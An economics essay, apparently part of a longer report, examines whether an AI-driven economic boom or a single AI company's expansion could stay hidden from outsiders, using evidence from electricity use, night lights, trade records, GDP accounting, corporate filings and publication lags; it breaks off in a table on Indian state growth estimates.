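A boom in factories and construction would be the easiest to detect. If AI ran robots or designed better production lines, the country would smelt more metal, pour more concrete and move more parts. New plants often go up on dark land at the edge of towns, where satellites record growth best. Trading partners would record extra sales of machinery and ore. China's newer industries left this kind of trace in electricity data in 2025, when makers of new energy vehicles (mostly electric cars) used over 20% more electricity and makers of wind turbines over 30% more, according to bne IntelliNews' *China's electricity consumption surpasses 10 trillion kWh for the first time*.

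A boom in services sold abroad would be harder to see. An AI company can earn billions of dollars a year from a data centre that covers a few square kilometres, so its light would be a poor guide to its income. Its sales don't pass through customs, and trading partners' records of services are patchy. Its computers may also be in another country, in which case one country can record the income while the other supplies the electricity. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, notes that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies.

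A boom in software, research and management used domestically would be the hardest to detect, because there would be no foreign customers whose records could be checked. The work would take place in offices that are already lit, so satellites would record little change.

| Boom | Night lights | Partners' records | Electricity | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and construction | New sites on dark land | More machinery and raw materials | Large rise | Large rise |
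| Services sold abroad | Data centres only | Chips and servers; services only in part | Rise wherever the data centres are | Almost none |
| Software, research and management used at home | Data centres only | Chips and servers, unless made at home | Rise, if the data centres are at home | Almost none |

An AI boom would barely show in freight data because computers are light for their price. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a rack of AI servers can weigh more than a pick-up truck. But a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 10,000 racks, which at two tonnes each would weigh 20,000 tonnes. A single train on China's main coal line can carry that much.

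### What ten gigawatts would add

Electricity use is the one trace that all three kinds of boom leave. A one-gigawatt load running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), so ten gigawatts use 87.6 TWh. In a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, that adds about 0.9% to consumption.

China uses slightly more electricity than in this example. It used 10,368 TWh in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*. Ten gigawatts of new data centres would have accounted for less than a fifth of that increase. The United States used about 4,200 TWh, so the same data centres would have added 2.1% to demand there, about as much as total demand grew that year.

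Ordinary weather can easily hide a 0.9% change in electricity use. India's use grew by 5.8% in the first four months of 2025, but an early and intense monsoon then reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps. Growth for the whole year was only 1.4%, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Analysts can correct for temperature and rainfall, but the correction would have to be very accurate to detect ten gigawatts of demand in a country the size of China.

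Electricity use also tracks the amount of computing poorly. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that by 2030 servers answering users' requests will do only 20% of the computing they could do, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. They assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws all of its rated power, the average is:

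0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%

If the owner gave the idle servers research to do and raised their use from 20% to 80%, their average power draw would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 20%, or 84% of the maximum. The servers would do four times as much computing with 2.3 times as much electricity. A state that already had many data centres could therefore start a large research programme without building anything new.

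The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Over the same period, people have started to use AI for reasoning, video and long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Because these two large changes push AI's electricity use in opposite directions, economists have no stable elasticity for converting that use into output.

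Some data centres also generate their own power, which electricity companies' sales figures would miss. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants for this purpose. The IEA slides in *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) show only 47 gigawatts for the United States, and the agency expects just 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres worldwide by 2030. These plants are hard to hide, however. To keep the supply reliable, developers have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, so ten gigawatts of computing would need 13 to 17 gigawatts of gas plants, with pipelines and exhaust.

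### What a kilowatt-hour of AI earns

How much electricity a boom needs depends on how much AI companies earn from each kilowatt-hour. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published figures that allow a rough estimate. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, gives the company's computing capacity and annualised revenue for three years. The table assumes the computers ran at full capacity all year.

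| | Revenue or GDP (billions of US dollars) | Electricity (TWh) | Dollars per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.14 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6 | 5.3 | 1.14 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over 20 | 16.6 | 1.20 |
| United States, 2025 | about 30,800 | 4,195 | about 7.30 |
| China, 2025 | about 19,500 | 10,368 | about 1.90 |

OpenAI earned about a sixth as much per kilowatt-hour as the American economy produced, and somewhat less than the Chinese economy produced. If its computers drew only half their capacity on average, it would have earned $2.40 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, still only a third of the American figure. Paid AI therefore leaves a large trace in electricity data for its size. To add 1% to US GDP at $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, AI companies would need about 257 TWh, or 6% of the country's electricity. In China they would need about 160 TWh, or 1.6%. These figures are rough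 because revenue is not the same as value added, and some of the revenue pays for imports.

The revenue from a kilowatt-hour can also change quickly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An OpenAI memo reported by Quartz (2026) put Anthropic's capacity in 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts. If revenue per kilowatt-hour had stayed the same, Anthropic would have needed about 17 gigawatts by the third quarter of 2026. But all the AI chips in the world needed an estimated 10 gigawatts or slightly more at the start of that year (The Decoder, 2026, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). If Anthropic's capacity tripled instead, it earned about four times as much per kilowatt-hour as a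 year earlier. The memo comes from a rival and may describe the end of 2025, so the true increase in revenue per kilowatt-hour could be smaller, but an economist who used the old ratio to estimate revenue from electricity use would still have missed most of the growth.

Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. A law firm might spend $1,000 on AI and use it to take on $20,000 of extra work. GDP would rise by about $20,000, but the AI company would report only $1,000 in revenue. If the government reported the other $19,000, it would show up in GDP per kilowatt-hour but not in AI revenue per kilowatt-hour.

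When users gain something without paying for it, the gain doesn't appear in either ratio. Someone who writes a will with a free chatbot, instead of paying a lawyer $300, has a will and $300 to spare. GDP counts market transactions, so the lost fee lowers it by $300 until the person spends the money on something else. The chatbot uses negligible electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a query uses less than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, so 30 queries would use less than the oven does in five minutes.

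An honest statistical office would also leave this unpaid value out of GDP, so it is not hidden growth. The same is true of much of what AI could do inside a government. Statisticians usually value public services at what they cost, so a ministry that uses AI to do twice as much research with the same staff and budget does not raise GDP. A state could become much more capable in this way while publishing accurate growth figures.

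### What the electricity data already show

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives as 28,600 TWh. Data centres' use grew by 17%, and that of data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. But data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in world demand.

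Data centres are much more prominent in the United States, where total electricity demand grew by 2% in 2025 and data centres accounted for about half of the increase. An economist looking only at the national total could mistake this for faster growth across the economy. A cold winter also raised demand, so even the rest of the increase was a poor guide to output.

No meter covers every data centre, so Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California estimate electricity use from market researchers' data on shipments of servers and chips. They estimate how many are still running, multiply by the average power each one draws, and add storage, networks and cooling. For 2024 they get 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity use. In their main scenario, this rises by 22% to about 234 TWh in 2025, and by another 29% to about 302 TWh in 2026.

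The increase for 2025, 42 TWh, is almost exactly half of the growth in American demand that the IEA reports. This offers limited reassurance because the two organisations use broadly similar methods. E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* reports another think tank's estimate of 256 TWh for American data centres in 2025. The estimates differ by 22 TWh, equivalent to 2.5 gigawatts running all year, even though companies in the US announce their data centres and utilities publish their plans.

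Estimates for China vary much more. The think tank quoted by E&E News puts Chinese data centres at 74 TWh in 2025. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives 1.2% of the country's electricity, or about 124 TWh. Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan* repeats a Chinese newspaper's figure of 1.6%, or about 166 TWh. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* finds estimates from around 100 to 200 TWh. Some of these sources probably count different things, since the Chinese newspaper refers to "computing power" rather than data centres. Still, the gap between 74 and 166 TWh is equivalent to more than ten gigawatts running all year, so China could have added the ten gigawatts in the example above without pushing its total outside the range of published estimates.

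Counting the buildings is one way to narrow this range. The IEA tracks the construction of large AI data centres by satellite and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months. In Epoch AI's inventory, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Larger sites are harder to overlook, but they are not usually remote. Kauf reports that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. In night-light images of a dense industrial region, a new data centre might look like another warehouse, and an analyst would need daytime images of its cooling equipment and power lines to tell the difference.

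### Chips at the border and AI in the accounts

For a country that buys its AI chips abroad, trade records should show a build-up more clearly than electricity data. If the servers for one gigawatt of capacity cost $30 billion, roughly in line with industry estimates, ten gigawatts would require $300 billion of imports. That is more than a tenth of what China imports in a year, while running those servers would add only 0.9% to its electricity use. The imports would also appear in the data before the servers start using electricity.

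Taiwan's trade figures already show the American AI build-up. Its exports to the United States rose by more than three quarters in 2025, largely because of AI servers and their parts. Chips and computers also drove much of the recent rise in China's imports, though their prices also changed sharply. But international customs codes have no separate heading for AI servers, which are recorded as computers or parts of computers.

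Chip sales are also hard to assign to countries. Smith and colleagues describe how a leading market researcher uses its worldwide total for custom AI chips as its figure for the United States, although Google runs some of its own in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Netherlands. Forecasts of how many chips manufacturers will ship in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions while revenue forecasts rose, partly because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Counting chips would therefore have given the wrong idea of the trend. A country that makes its own chips or smuggles them in would leave even less evidence in its trading partners' records.

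Once the servers arrive, national accounts treat them as investment. In the US accounts, a data centre's building counts as structures, its servers as equipment, and its software as intellectual property. Statisticians then subtract imports to calculate GDP, as with China's stocks of imported copper. If a company spends $15 billion on American construction and $35 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $50 billion, imports rise by $35 billion, and GDP rises by $15 billion.

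GDP calculations subtract imports, and ignoring that subtraction makes the AI boom's contribution to growth look larger than it is. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. This correctly shows where spending was growing, but much of the equipment was imported. Without the AI boom, both investment and imports would have been lower.

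The accounts record the building of data centres much better than they record what AI does afterwards. When a business buys AI services, statisticians treat the services as an input, like electricity, so they affect GDP only through what the business sells. When a company writes software for its own use, American statisticians estimate the software's value from its costs, mainly programmers' pay. If AI lets the same programmers write twice as much useful software, this estimate hardly changes, and if the company then dismisses half of them, it can fall. The official figures could therefore miss a boom in AI-written software even if nobody tried to conceal it.

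Under the United Nations' 2025 revision of its accounting standard, countries should show AI separately within software and count data as an asset. Most countries will take several years to adopt the revision. Even then, an AI line in the accounts would measure what companies spend on AI more reliably than what they get from it.

### Ireland's GDP in 2015

Ireland is the best example of GDP growing with little physical trace. In July 2016 its statistics office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, a figure it later revised to about 25%. Employment grew by only 2 to 3%. Most of the jump in GDP came from a few multinational companies moving intangible assets, such as patents and design rights, to their Irish subsidiaries. Expanding production on that scale would have required far more workers, buildings and power.

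Moving a patent to a country can raise that country's GDP because national accounts follow who owns a product rather than where it travels. For example, an Irish subsidiary that owns a phone's design pays a factory in China $200 to assemble each phone, then sells it in Germany for $600. The phone goes directly from China to Germany, so Irish customs has no record of it. But the Irish accounts record an export of $600 and production costs of $200, so each phone adds $400 to Ireland's GDP.

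The Irish statisticians followed international rules, and nobody accused them of fraud. But a foreign economist who knew only the GDP figure and the usual proxies would have concluded that Ireland was greatly overstating its growth. The statisticians later introduced a separate measure, modified gross national income, which removes much of the effect of relocated intellectual property and is a better guide to activity in Ireland.

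An AI model would be even easier to move than a phone design, since the product is a file. If a company transferred the rights to its model to a foreign subsidiary, the income from it would appear in the GDP of the subsidiary's country, even if the engineers and data centres stayed where they were. The first country would then report slower growth than its people and machines had achieved. Some of its growth would be hidden, and the whole arrangement could be legal. Electricity data would show which country had the data centres and GDP would show which had the contracts, but neither would show where people had developed the model.

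### AI as an excuse for overstated GDP

A government that exaggerates its growth could also cite Ireland's example. If its reported GDP grew faster than its lights, freight and electricity use, it could say that the difference came from AI and other advanced industries that those measures don't capture. Outsiders need a way to test that explanation, because it will sometimes be true.

Rhodium Group tried such a test on China in January 2026. In *China's “New” Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, Tian, Wright and Feng (2026) ask whether new industries have grown enough to replace property, infrastructure and petrol cars. They start from official input-output tables for 2023, which show what each industry buys from the others and how much it sells to final buyers, then estimate the 2025 figures from prices, sales, investment and trade. The tables contain nothing specific on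 AI, so the AI estimates come from a Chinese ministry, a state research institute and industry associations.

| Output (billions of yuan) | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, infrastructure and petrol cars | 29,293 | 23,231 | −6,062 |
| All new industries | 7,213 | 8,781 | +1,568 |
| AI, included in the line above | 790 | 1,264 | +474 |
| GDP | 130,097 | 140,184 | +10,087 |

The old industries shrank from 23% to 17% of GDP, while the new ones grew from 5.5% to 6.3%. Tian and colleagues write that the decline was about six times as large as the gain, although the yuan figures in their table give a ratio of about four. By either ratio, the new industries made up for no more than about a quarter of the decline. AI grew by 60% in two years but added only about 0.2% of GDP a year. That estimate is probably too high, because Tian and colleagues did not subtract imported chips.

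They also calculate how much the new industries would have to expand to keep the economy growing at 5%. They think investment would have to contribute about two percentage points of that growth each year. Electric cars may already have passed their fastest growth. Excluding them, the new industries would have to grow roughly sevenfold in five years, even if property and the other old industries stopped shrinking. In 2026 alone they would need 2.8 trillion yuan of extra investment, on top of an estimated 2.3 trillion in 2025.

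The test favours Rhodium's conclusion because it compares output in current prices, while the 5% target is for real growth and prices in the new industries have been falling. Battery production more than doubled in volume between 2023 and 2025 but rose only 25% in value. At 2023 prices, the extra batteries would have been worth at least 918 billion yuan instead of 227 billion. That is about 0.7% of GDP over two years instead of 0.2%, before subtracting what the battery makers bought from other industries. Correcting for prices would make the new industries look considerably more important, but batteries alone would offset only a small part of a 6 trillion yuan fall.

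Tian and colleagues also measure the industries that make AI, not those that use it. If AI helped banks, hospitals and shops produce more, most of the gain would not appear in their table. They accept that AI could bring faster productivity growth elsewhere, and that investment in AI or robotics might more than double for a year or two.

Electricity use provides a second check on the claim that AI sales could explain China's growth. Rhodium's estimates of growth in 2025 are at least two percentage points below the official figure. Two points of China's GDP is about 2.8 trillion yuan, or $390 billion. If Chinese companies earned $1.20 to $2.40 per kilowatt-hour, as OpenAI did, selling that much extra AI would take another 160 to 325 TWh in one year. The whole Chinese services sector, which includes far more than data centres, increased its use by about 150 TWh in 2025. AI sales could explain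 a small part of the gap, but could not plausibly explain all of it unless Chinese companies earned much more per kilowatt-hour than OpenAI did.

This calculation can't rule out a large rise in productivity among the businesses that use AI, since they might need little extra power. But GDP only includes such gains if they end up in somebody's income. A government that attributes its growth to AI should therefore be able to show higher profits, wages or tax receipts in the industries concerned. It couldn't cite the free benefits that users enjoy, because GDP doesn't include them.

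## Could one company's AI-driven expansion stay hidden?

A company can grow enormously without noticeably changing its country's growth figures. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Even if the whole increase had been value added in the United States, it would have been only about 0.1% of American GDP for those six months. Henderson and colleagues estimate that official growth rates are typically off by about 0.6 percentage points a year even in developing countries with fairly good statistics.

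A company can also earn its revenue in one country, run its computers in another and book its profits in a third, as multinationals did when they moved patents to Ireland. No single country's data would then show the whole expansion.

Outsiders therefore have to look for records of a company's dealings with others. It files accounts and tax returns, pays staff, and applies for permits and power connections. Its suppliers, customers and investors keep their own books, which work like mirror statistics.

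Tax returns and payrolls are poor guides to an AI company's growth. Tax offices usually keep returns confidential, and a tax on profits is little help in measuring the growth of a company that doesn't make a profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year when its revenue grew more than 13-fold. An estimate of its sales based on the size of its staff would have been far too low, because its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion came to $3.2 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had at the end of September.

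### Counting customers

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his shops were doing. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, tested a satellite version. They used 4.7 million daily observations from 2011 to 2017, covering 67,078 stores that belonged to 44 American retailers. For each retailer, they divided the number of cars by the number of parking spaces, then compared this fill rate with the rate at the same stores a year earlier. Target's fill rate in the third quarter of 2016, for example, was 26.4%, down from 26.9%.

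Over 650 company-quarters, car-park fill rates helped to predict sales. When growth in a retailer's fill rate was one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) higher, its sales growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher. Investors had not fully allowed for this. In the three days around the announcement of results, shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had done best beat comparable shares by 1.7%, while shares in the worst 25% lagged comparable shares by 3.1%.

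The satellite images were much better at revealing bad news than good news. A fall in the fill rate had nearly three times as much effect on predicted sales as an equal rise, so a retailer's hidden boom would be harder to detect than a hidden slump. The previous quarter's sales growth was also about five times as strong a predictor as the car-park data, and outsiders don't have that figure for a company that publishes nothing. The satellites covered only 58% of stores, passed over at about the same time each day, and could not see underground parking.

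People can also count a company's customers in person. In January 2020 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, circulated an anonymous report accusing Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, of inventing sales. Investigators had watched Luckin's shops, counted the customers and collected receipts. That December the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the company with fraud. In *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020), the SEC alleges that Luckin fabricated more than $300 million in retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020.

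The SEC alleged, Rappler reports, that Luckin managers created a fake operations database and altered bank records to deceive even Luckin's own finance department. But they couldn't change how many people walked into its shops. The fraud was also large, with revenue overstated by 28% in one quarter and 45% in another, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020).

A small sample is enough to detect a 45% overstatement. Suppose a chain reports an average of 400 orders per shop per day when the true average is 276. If the daily count at a shop typically differs from the true average by 150, the average of 100 randomly chosen shop-days is typically off by 150/√100, or 15 orders. The gap between the reported and true averages is 124 orders, more than eight times that sampling error.

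The same method would work on a chain that understated its sales, but not on an AI company, whose customers send their requests over the internet.

### Turbines in Memphis

An AI company's power supply is easier to observe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 of them, according to Gas Outlook.

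Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) gives their combined capacity as 422 megawatts, almost the same as that of a nearby public gas power station. Ordinary photographs can't show whether a turbine is running, so in April the law center, which opposed the project, commissioned thermal images. These showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines. xAI later obtained a permit for 15 permanent turbines and removed the unpermitted ones, according to Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

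Running at full capacity all year, the 35 turbines would produce about 3.7 TWh, less than 0.1% of American electricity use. They would never have shown up in national data, but photographs from a single flight revealed them. However, the photographs came nine months after the data centre opened, and the law centre writes that Memphis officials had not known how xAI would power it.

The images also revealed little about xAI's business. Heat in a photograph shows that a turbine is running, but not how much electricity it has produced over a month. Even that figure wouldn't show whether the computers were serving customers or training a new model.

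### OpenAI's losses in Microsoft's accounts

OpenAI is not publicly traded and does not publish accounts, but Microsoft is publicly traded and owns a large stake in it. Under the equity method, Microsoft includes its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Dividing that share by the size of the stake gives an estimate of OpenAI's total profit or loss.

Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion for the quarter ending in September 2025. If Microsoft's stake was 27%, OpenAI's total loss for the quarter would be 3.1 / 0.27, or about $11.5 billion. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* puts it at up to $12.1 billion.

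The estimate depends on whether the loss is measured before or after tax, and on the size of Microsoft's stake. The $3.1 billion is after tax. An analyst quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* put the pre-tax OpenAI loss within Microsoft's "other income" at $4.1 billion, which implies a total OpenAI loss of $15.2 billion at a 27% stake. However, the 27% stake comes from an agreement made after the quarter ended. If Microsoft's share during the quarter was a third, the $4.1 billion implies a total loss of $12.3 billion.

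OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the Financial Times the following June, more than seven months after Microsoft's report. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026) gives an operating loss of $20.9 billion for the year and a net loss of $38.5 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge. Investors held rights that counted as a debt, which grew as OpenAI became more valuable. Microsoft's share of the loss probably included part of that charge, because otherwise a single quarter would account for more than half of the year's operating loss. Outsiders could correctly infer from Microsoft's report that OpenAI was losing billions, but not how much of the loss came from running the business.

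Microsoft's accounts were much less informative in other periods. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense*, its annual report for the year to June 2025 included such losses in a $4.7 billion line called "other, net" and did not name OpenAI. Two quarters after the $3.1 billion figure, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by only $14 million. The same division would give an OpenAI loss of only about $52 million, though a news headline in May 2026 described its first-quarter losses as still deep. Microsoft reports the net effect, so gains on its stake may have cancelled out most of its share of the losses.

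Suppliers can see more. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total spending, so Microsoft could follow much of OpenAI's expansion in its own books.

Figures that a private company volunteers also need careful reading. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, while the leaked accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion for the year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Both figures can be right, because annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and OpenAI's monthly revenue had reached $2 billion by the end of the year.

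### What Anthropic's listing made public

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, known as an S-1, with detailed accounts. Anthropic sent the regulator, the SEC, a confidential draft on 1 June and published the S-1 almost five months later, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026).

In June, Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, tried to reconstruct Anthropic's accounts from public records. Its report, *Anthropic's S-1*, listed several questions that only the filing itself would answer, including what Anthropic spent to earn its revenue, which products brought it in, and how far the company depended on a few large customers.

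The filing showed that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue passed through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. These three companies could probably see much of its growth long before the public did.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. This implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion and, since the half-year total was $16.3 billion, first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion. Quarterly revenue therefore grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, and Anthropic published the accounts nearly four months after the end of June.

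The growth was publicly reported during that time. A Chinese financial news site reported in a headline on 21 May that Anthropic expected its second-quarter revenue to double. A draft prospectus leaked in September showed $518 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Mowshowitz, reading the public filing a month later, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, though the two figures may count different contracts. The filing mainly replaced leaks and forecasts with figures for which the company is legally responsible.

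Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving the full accounts out of the filing. Mowshowitz thinks it was unrealistic to expect full accounts, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier.

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, a figure that could easily mislead someone looking for signs of a boom. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable, so Anthropic's success made its reported loss larger. An outsider who saw only an investor's share of that loss, as with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, might conclude that the company was collapsing.

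### Listed, private or protected by a government

A listed company would find it hardest to hide growth, because it must publish accounts every quarter and its shareholders would lose money if it understated its earnings. But a very large one could conceal an AI boom without publishing a false number. If a company with yearly sales of $300 billion made an extra $5 billion in sales from AI, its total sales would rise by less than 2%, and it could report the increase within a broad category such as cloud services.

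Private companies in the United States can usually keep their accounts secret. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and the public didn't get a detailed look at its finances for five years. But private AI companies have mostly wanted to advertise their growth, because they need investors' money to pay for computers. A company that had already raised enough would have less reason to do so. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion.

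A government that wanted to help could remove many of the remaining records, for example by granting small exemptions like the one at xAI's second site, in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators decided that the turbines there temporarily did not need permits because they stood on trailers, according to DroneXL (2026). The federal Environmental Protection Agency said on 15 January 2026 that such turbines do need permits, but thermal images from nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running.

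The exemption removed a public record of the turbines, but anyone with a thermal camera could still find them. The regulator's emails also recorded 46 turbines at the site on 6 May and 57 on 15 May, according to Memphis Flyer.

Mississippi exempted xAI from a rule but did not try to hide the plant. A national government could close the airspace, classify the contracts and buy the company's products itself, so that the customer would also keep the secret. It would have to be thorough, because one set of records can reveal what another omits, as tax filings did with Russia's microchip importers. Foreign suppliers would be harder to control, though they might also stay silent if the sales broke export rules.

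### Gains that never reach a customer

Growth is hardest to see when a company uses its AI for its own work and doesn't sell the results. Suppose an AI company's researchers become twice as productive. If it keeps the same staff and computers and sells the same products, its revenue, payroll and power use don't change. If it takes computers away from customers to do more research, its revenue falls, and outsiders may think it is in trouble even though its research is speeding up.

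Accounts can show how much a company spends on work it hasn't yet sold. According to people's reading of leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion in 2025 for research and development, mostly training models. Serving customers cost about $6 billion. A large part of OpenAI's computing therefore went into work that nobody had yet bought, and the accounts don't show how much that work achieved.

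Almost everything outsiders know about the use of AI inside Anthropic comes from the company itself. In June 2026 it said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code it put into use (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). In September it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The October filing put Claude's share of code at more than 90% for September and added that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity, but 45 times as much code doesn't necessarily mean 45 times as much useful software.

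Anthropic chose to publish the June and September figures before it had to publish its accounts, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to make its technology look impressive. A company that wanted to hide the same progress could have said nothing. Securities law would eventually have required Anthropic to publish accounts, but revenue and costs alone would not have shown whether people or AI wrote its code.

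These internal gains may matter more than current sales. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company says progress will soon accelerate drastically. If that happened and Anthropic kept the improved models for its own research, outsiders would have no new product to test and no sales to count. They would have to rely for information on the company, its staff, or anyone it had allowed inside to evaluate its systems.

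## How long could an AI-driven expansion go undetected?

An AI-driven expansion could go undetected for anywhere from a few months to most of a decade, depending mainly on how much of it shows up in light, electricity or trade. Much of the data arrives quickly, but these proxies are noisy, so economists may need years of observations to tell faint signs of a boom from a run of errors.

### When the data arrive

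| Check | New data | Typical publication lag |
|---|---|---|
| Daily night lights | Every night | Hours |
| Monthly night lights | Every month | Varies; one public copy was 15 months behind |
| Annual night lights, joined to older series | Every year | About 5 months |
| Ship tracking | Continuously | Minutes to days |
| Electricity | Daily to monthly | A day to several weeks |
| Trading partners' customs records | Every month | One to two months for large economies |
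| Quarterly GDP | Every quarter | About two months in India |
| Output of Indian states | Every year | 12 to 18 months |
| Accounts of listed companies | Every quarter | Four to seven weeks |
| Accounts of private companies | Often never | No fixed date |

Night-light data can be the fastest or among the slowest of these, depending on how much it is cleaned. NASA's *Black Marble Data Access and Tools* offers images in near real time. LANCE, NASA's system for urgent satellite data, aims to process VIIRS images within three hours, and relaxes some of its rules on supporting data to do so. Monthly averages are less noisy but have gaps. According to Earth Observation Group's *See the World at Night*, long summer days reduce coverage of the northern hemisphere. Google's *VIIRS Nighttime Day/Night Band Composites Version 1* warns that a reading of zero doesn't necessarily mean there were no lights.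 As of June 2026, Google's copy of the monthly series still ended in March 2025.

The annual series that economists prefer for long comparisons takes longer to show a boom. The latest edition of *Harmonized Nighttime Lights, 1992–2025* came out on 5 June 2026, so a boom that began in January 2025 would first have appeared in the series 17 months after it started.

The delay in publishing official GDP also limits how fast anyone can find hidden growth, because the test compares the official figure with a proxy. Bhadury, Ghosh and Kumar, in *Nowcasting Indian GDP growth using a Dynamic Factor Model*, put India's lag at seven to eight weeks. In 2026, the figure for July to September was due at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *The state of industry* (2026). An economist with a three-hour-old satellite image would still have to wait about two months for the official figure.

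A large enough shock is obvious without GDP data. After India imposed a national lockdown on 25 March 2020, electricity use was a quarter below normal throughout April and averaged 13.5% below normal in May, as *Examining the Economic Impact of COVID-19 in India through Daily Electricity Consumption* reports. But a boom is unlikely to change electricity use by a quarter within days, and its start date may be secret.

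### Faster estimates for Indian states

Late data is a bigger problem for India's state governments than for its national government. Business Standard's *Satellite lights, Google Trends can help estimate state growth* (2026) reports that official figures for state output appear once a year, typically 12 to 18 months late. Suppose a state's economy began to boom in April 2025, at the start of India's financial year. That year ended in March 2026, so the official figure would arrive between March and September 2027, about two to two and a half years after the boom began.

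In October 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, published a study by three of its staff that estimates Indian states' economic growth every quarter. Their statistical model combines Black Marble night lights, data on how often people search Google for topics such as jobs, property and travel, and each state's past growth. The researchers tested the model by estimating growth for each quarter using only the information available by then, and comparing the estimates with official figures.

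The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points, as reported in Makhana Mornings' *How the RBI uses toll and satellite data to track activity* (2026). This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses.

| What the model uses | Maharashtra | Karnataka | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth only | 2.71 | 2.88 | 5.10 |
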